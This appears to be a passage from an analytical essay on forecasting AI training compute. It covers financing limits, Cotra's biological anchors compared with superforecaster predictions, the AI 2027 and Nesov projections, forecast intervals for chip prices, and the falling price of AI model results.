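Opinions differ most about money. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost at $38 billion per gigawatt. It also found that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

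Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, citing how investors financed Anthropic's expansion. A separate company borrows to buy Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Investors committed $34.5 billion on these terms and lent another $15.2 billion for data centres, with similar support from Google. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the plan.

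This is good evidence that a developer can borrow several times its revenue. But investors put up only $4.5 billion of the chip money without Broadcom's support, and they charged 8.5 percent interest on it, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the rest. The method works as long as suppliers are willing to take on the risk. The financing also covers less than two gigawatts, and is little evidence of whether lenders would fund a single system costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

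Developers often have to commit to computing before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. A forecast of their spending therefore depends on how much revenue they and their lenders expect.

### Cotra's forecast and the tournament

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing to train AI that transforms the economy. In her report, known as the biological anchors report, she based the amount needed on comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain. She then projected hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods to estimate the date.

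Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which participants forecast some of the same quantities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's figures with the median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later evidence |
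|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | depends on the price used |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | hundreds of millions |
| Doubling time of spending on it | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | about 7 months since 2020 |
| Halving time of computing needed for a result | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years, estimated in 2022 |

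Multiplying operations per dollar by the cost of the largest run gives each forecast's implied training compute. The superforecasters' figures imply 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. By Nesov's estimate, OpenAI had used 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament, and the largest runs of 2024 used about 3 × 10²⁶. The superforecasters' implied figure was too low by a factor of about 12. Cotra's figures imply 3.8 × 10²⁷ for 2025, nearly eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. That figure combines a spending forecast from 2020 with a price from Cotra's 2022 update. By the time of the update, Cotra already thought a $1 billion run by 2025 less likely.

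Considering hardware alone, Hadshar judged in 2023 that both forecasts were already wrong and that Cotra's would prove closer, which implies that both were too low. Rental prices suggest instead that Cotra's forecast was too high. In October 2025, an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract. At the 50 percent utilisation that Cotra's update assumed, it did about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per dollar, which is about a third of Cotra's forecast even after adjusting for inflation since 2020. Cotra had assumed that large companies paid a half to a third of the usual price, so some developers may have come closer to the forecast.

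The halving and doubling times describe trends over decades, so a few years of data can't settle them, but the forecasts depend on them. Cotra's inputs gave a 46 percent chance that enough computing would be attainable by 2050, while the superforecasters' inputs in the same model gave about 20 percent. Spending assumptions explained more of that gap than any other input, including hardware prices.

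### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean (2025) estimates the computing available in that scenario from the supply of chips instead of their price. *Compute Forecast* projects that chips will become 1.35 times as efficient per unit of area each year, and that makers will produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Total computing would then grow about 2.25 times a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The leading developer's share of that total would grow by half each year, so its own computing would grow 3.4 times a year.

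The supply forecast has held up well so far. Dean projected 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million, and correctly named packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. OpenAI's computing grew a little faster than the forecast for a leading developer. The scenario was less accurate about its first training run, which was to use 10²⁷ operations by May 2025, twice as many as Grok 4 used.

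Dean used prices mainly to estimate what the computing would cost, and that estimate seems to have been too low. Dean forecast that each H100 equivalent would cost $20,000 in 2026, including the data centre, and draw 700 watts. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, 700 watts of capacity costs nearly $27,000. Dean also forecast $600 billion of AI data-centre spending for 2026, well below Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $1 trillion.

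Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth in chip area after 2027, from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, total chip output would then grow about 1.7 times a year.

### Will growth slow after 2028?

Nesov argues that growth in training compute will slow sharply once developers can no longer keep multiplying their spending. The largest training system grew from 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022 to a planned 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, a factor of about 3.55 a year. Its cost grew by a factor of about 2.35 a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers barely plausible. The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and he thinks nobody will build it unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

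If spending stops growing, computing will grow only as fast as price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year. The largest system would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take ln 2,000 / ln 1.4, or 22.6 years, until about 2050. It would take 19 years if price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, and 42 years if it improved by a factor of 1.2.

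Readers replied that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink when demand stopped growing, which would make systems cheaper. Nesov answered that removing 60 percent of a system's cost would shorten the 22.5 years by only 2.8, because it can happen only once. Another reply estimated growth from supply, as Dean does. If chip production grows by a factor of 1.3 each year and efficiency by 1.2, computing grows by a factor of 1.56, a slowdown by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7. Nesov agreed that spending would probably still grow somewhat, and moved the date from 2050 to about 2045.

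The slowdown may be worse than Nesov calculates, because the calculation treats the price trend as independent of spending, a convenient assumption that is probably wrong over twenty years. Chip progress has needed a research effort that doubles every ten years, and chipmakers paid for it out of growing sales. If sales stopped growing, price-performance might also stop improving by 1.4 times a year.

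Nesov's forecast for 2026 was close. He expected a training system with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. For 2028 he projected 15 million. Epoch AI expects a much larger site, Meta's Hyperion, to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Developers can train across several sites, but a single site of 15 million would take two years to build, so work on it would have to be under way already. Growth at single sites may therefore slow before developers run out of money.

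The best reply to Nesov is that AI may earn enough to keep spending growing, a possibility he explicitly leaves open. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Revenue on that scale makes a $140 billion system much easier to imagine, though it is still far from enough to pay for a $770 billion one. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing supply. Once the leading developers can no longer gain share, quadrupling their computing each year would require capital spending to more than double annually from about $1 trillion.

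Slower growth in computing power would not stop AI progress at once. One reader expected the effect to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, because researchers take time to learn how to use the machines they already have.

### Attaching an interval to the price trend

The nine factors in the forecast table each assume a constant rate, so they give no idea how likely the price trend is to change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate this from the history of other technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

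*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. A bad year moves the starting point of every later year, whereas in an ordinary trend line the cost returns to the line. If the forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is:

Variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The term *τ* represents the accumulated shocks. The term *τ*²/*m* represents the error from misjudging the trend. This error grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks with more data.

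To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and made more than 6,000 forecasts as if they were living in the past. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to follow each other. They allowed for this with a correlation parameter *θ*, which fits best at 0.63, and replaced the bracket with:

[−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] / (1 + *θ*²)

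If AI chips improve by a factor of 1.37 a year, *μ* is −0.315. This example assumes that the rate comes from 16 years of data. Epoch AI's new series is too short to measure *K*, but across the 53 technologies *K* is roughly 0.02 + 0.76 times the rate of improvement, which gives 0.26. For a forecast four years ahead, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 4 + 16/16 = 5. The corrected bracket is 8.3, so the standard deviation is 0.26 × √8.3 = 0.75. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, which is a factor of 4.3 in either direction.

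| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.8 to 15 |
| 10 | 23 | 1.5 to 360 |

This method gives about a 5 percent chance that a dollar will buy no more computing in 2030 than in 2026. The range of 2.1 to 4.9 in the forecast table covers only the middle of the distribution. Even if spending were certain to double every year, the forecast for growth in training compute would still range from 13 to 245 times.

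The value of *K* deserves the most scrutiny. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in natural logs with a *K* of 0.24, a much steadier decline than the general relation predicts. If AI chips were as steady relative to their rate of progress, *K* would be about 0.15 and the four-year interval would be 1.5 to 8.3. DRAM was less steady, with a *K* of 0.38. Rents may be more volatile still, since H100 rents rose by a third or more in 2026 and the one-year interval allows a price rise of at most 23 percent.

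Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, so the method describes technologies that kept getting cheaper. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast over horizons of more than 11 years. Both points suggest that the lower end of the interval should be somewhat lower.

Forecasters sometimes use Wright's law instead of Moore's law. It ties falling costs to the total number of units produced, so it would seem to predict rapid cost declines for AI chips, whose production is growing fast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of the two methods predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore little reason to narrow the forecast interval.

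### Cheaper hardware and cheaper results

A user who wants an answer from an AI model doesn't care how many operations it takes. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured what users paid for a given level of performance between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote during a test by the lowest available price, then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score. Their main results cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

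The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on difficult science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On a test of repairing real software the factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year, far faster than any estimate for chips.

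The paper also looks at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, to separate the causes. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so the fall in their price should reflect technology. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of algorithms, which here includes better training data and more efficient model designs. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives an estimate of the effect of competition.

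| Yearly factor | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total price fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues made a small conversion error in the hardware factor. They used an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.30, but treated it as a 30 percent yearly fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43. Correcting this raises the contribution of algorithms to about 3.5, while using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 lowers it to 3.1. Both results still support their conclusion of roughly threefold progress.

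The split between algorithms and competition is less certain. The estimate for open-weight models on the science questions is 4.6, with a 90 percent interval of 2.2 to 9.6, so its difference from the 5.3 for all models could be due to chance. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model rather than only the best value, the price fell by a factor of only 1.2. The study also ended before chip rents rose in 2026. Since then, hardware has probably been pushing up the price of results for developers that rent chips.

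The price of achieving a given score on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Yet the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. If the price of a given amount of reasoning falls tenfold but a better score takes a hundred times as much reasoning, the better score costs ten times as much.

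Counting operations can miss improvements in hardware. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold.

The equation for training compute leaves out these factors because it counts only operations. They matter when forecasting what developers can do with those operations. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall 81-fold by 2030, compared with the 3.5-fold gain from cheaper hardware in the middle row of the forecast. The 81-fold figure is extrapolated from nineteen months of data on running models, and training them may not become more efficient at the same rate.
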